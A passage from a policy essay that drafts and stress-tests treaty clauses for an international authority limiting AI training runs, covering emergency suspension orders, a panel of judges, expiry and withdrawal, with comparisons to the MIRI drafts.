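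Scher and colleagues regard the threat of force as central to their agreement, and leaving it out would weaken deterrence. States would keep whatever right of self-defence the UN Charter gives them, but they would lose a treaty that treats crossing a numerical limit as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The last two sentences respond to the American case, in which a disclaimer attached to one instrument did not restrain the use of another.

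Emergency clause: *If a training run or a newly discovered method creates the danger described in the purpose clause, the Director-General may suspend the run, or lower a threshold by more than the yearly limit, and shall publish the reasons within 48 hours. The order ends after seven days unless ten council members confirm it, and after ninety days in any case. Nobody may issue a second order about the same run or method. Two-thirds of all members may make the change permanent. Any five council members may demand that the Director-General decide within three days whether to issue an order.*

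This adapts the emergency checklist drawn from the WHO's record. The ban on a second order closes the gap in the MIRI drafts. It names the run or method because an official could evade a ban on reissuing "the same order" by changing a word. The drawback is that the protection ends if the members have not voted within ninety days, even though the danger may remain.

Arbiter: *Nine judges, whom two-thirds of the members elect for single terms of nine years, decide whether the authority has exceeded this mandate. Any member, developer or person whom an order affects may apply to them. They rule within seven days on emergency orders and within sixty days on everything else. Where a power is doubtful, they shall decide that the authority does not have it. Three-quarters of the members may correct an interpretation for future cases. If a seat stays empty for ninety days, the President of the International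 Court of Justice fills it from a list that the members approved earlier.*

The fourth sentence reverses the presumption of validity that the International Court of Justice applied to the UN in 1962. This reversal would sometimes block a useful measure, but members could then grant the power openly. Developers and researchers need the right to apply because governments may tolerate an excess of power that affects somebody else. The judges should also hear any charge against the Director-General before members vote on dismissal. José Bustani was denied such a hearing in 2002.

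Expiry: *The authority's power to change thresholds and refuse training runs ends after five years unless two-thirds of all members renew it for another five. If they do not, the thresholds and refusals in force stay in force for two more years. Reports and inspections continue for as long as the treaty does. If the members adopt no budget, the authority may spend each month a twelfth of the last one. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, and inspections continue in its territory until then.*

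### The same tests on the bounded mandate

The hundredfold method would be hard to control under this mandate. An uninspected cluster of sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to reach 10^25 FLOP. With the new method, it could get an equivalent result from 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 73 days. The Director-General could lower the permission threshold to 10^23 at once, and the council could keep it there for ninety days. The yearly limit allows only a tenfold change, so members would have to vote for a larger one. Large companies would still need permission, because their data centres are open to inspection, but a small group with hidden chips might not be caught. The mandate leaves this risk in place to keep inspectors out of homes and small offices. The MIRI drafts would deal with the method better if their wider inspections were practicable.

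If the authority tried to extend its power from training to research, it would breach an express prohibition, and a researcher could go to the judges. Officials might try to get round the prohibition by calling an experiment a training run, but that would work only above the reporting threshold, where the experiment is a training run and already falls under the mandate. The drawback of leaving research outside the mandate is that algorithms keep improving, as Scher and colleagues warn, so the thresholds would have to keep falling until they covered many harmless projects. If members decide that they need a ban on research, they can add one through a protocol with its own definition and limits, which each state would ratify.

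No single member could block a renewal, which needs the votes of two-thirds of all members. If more than a third refused, the limits would stay in force for two more years, though the sixfold yearly gains would loosen them by a factor of 36 over that time. Inspections would continue. A blocked budget or a vacant judge's seat would not stop the work either.

The member that lost the vote could still leave. To prevent this, the MIRI drafts would require a departing state to give up its large AI chip clusters, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so except under a threat of force. The bounded mandate requires only a year's notice. If either country left, the authority would keep inspecting the remaining members but would have no power over a large share of the developers it was founded to check.
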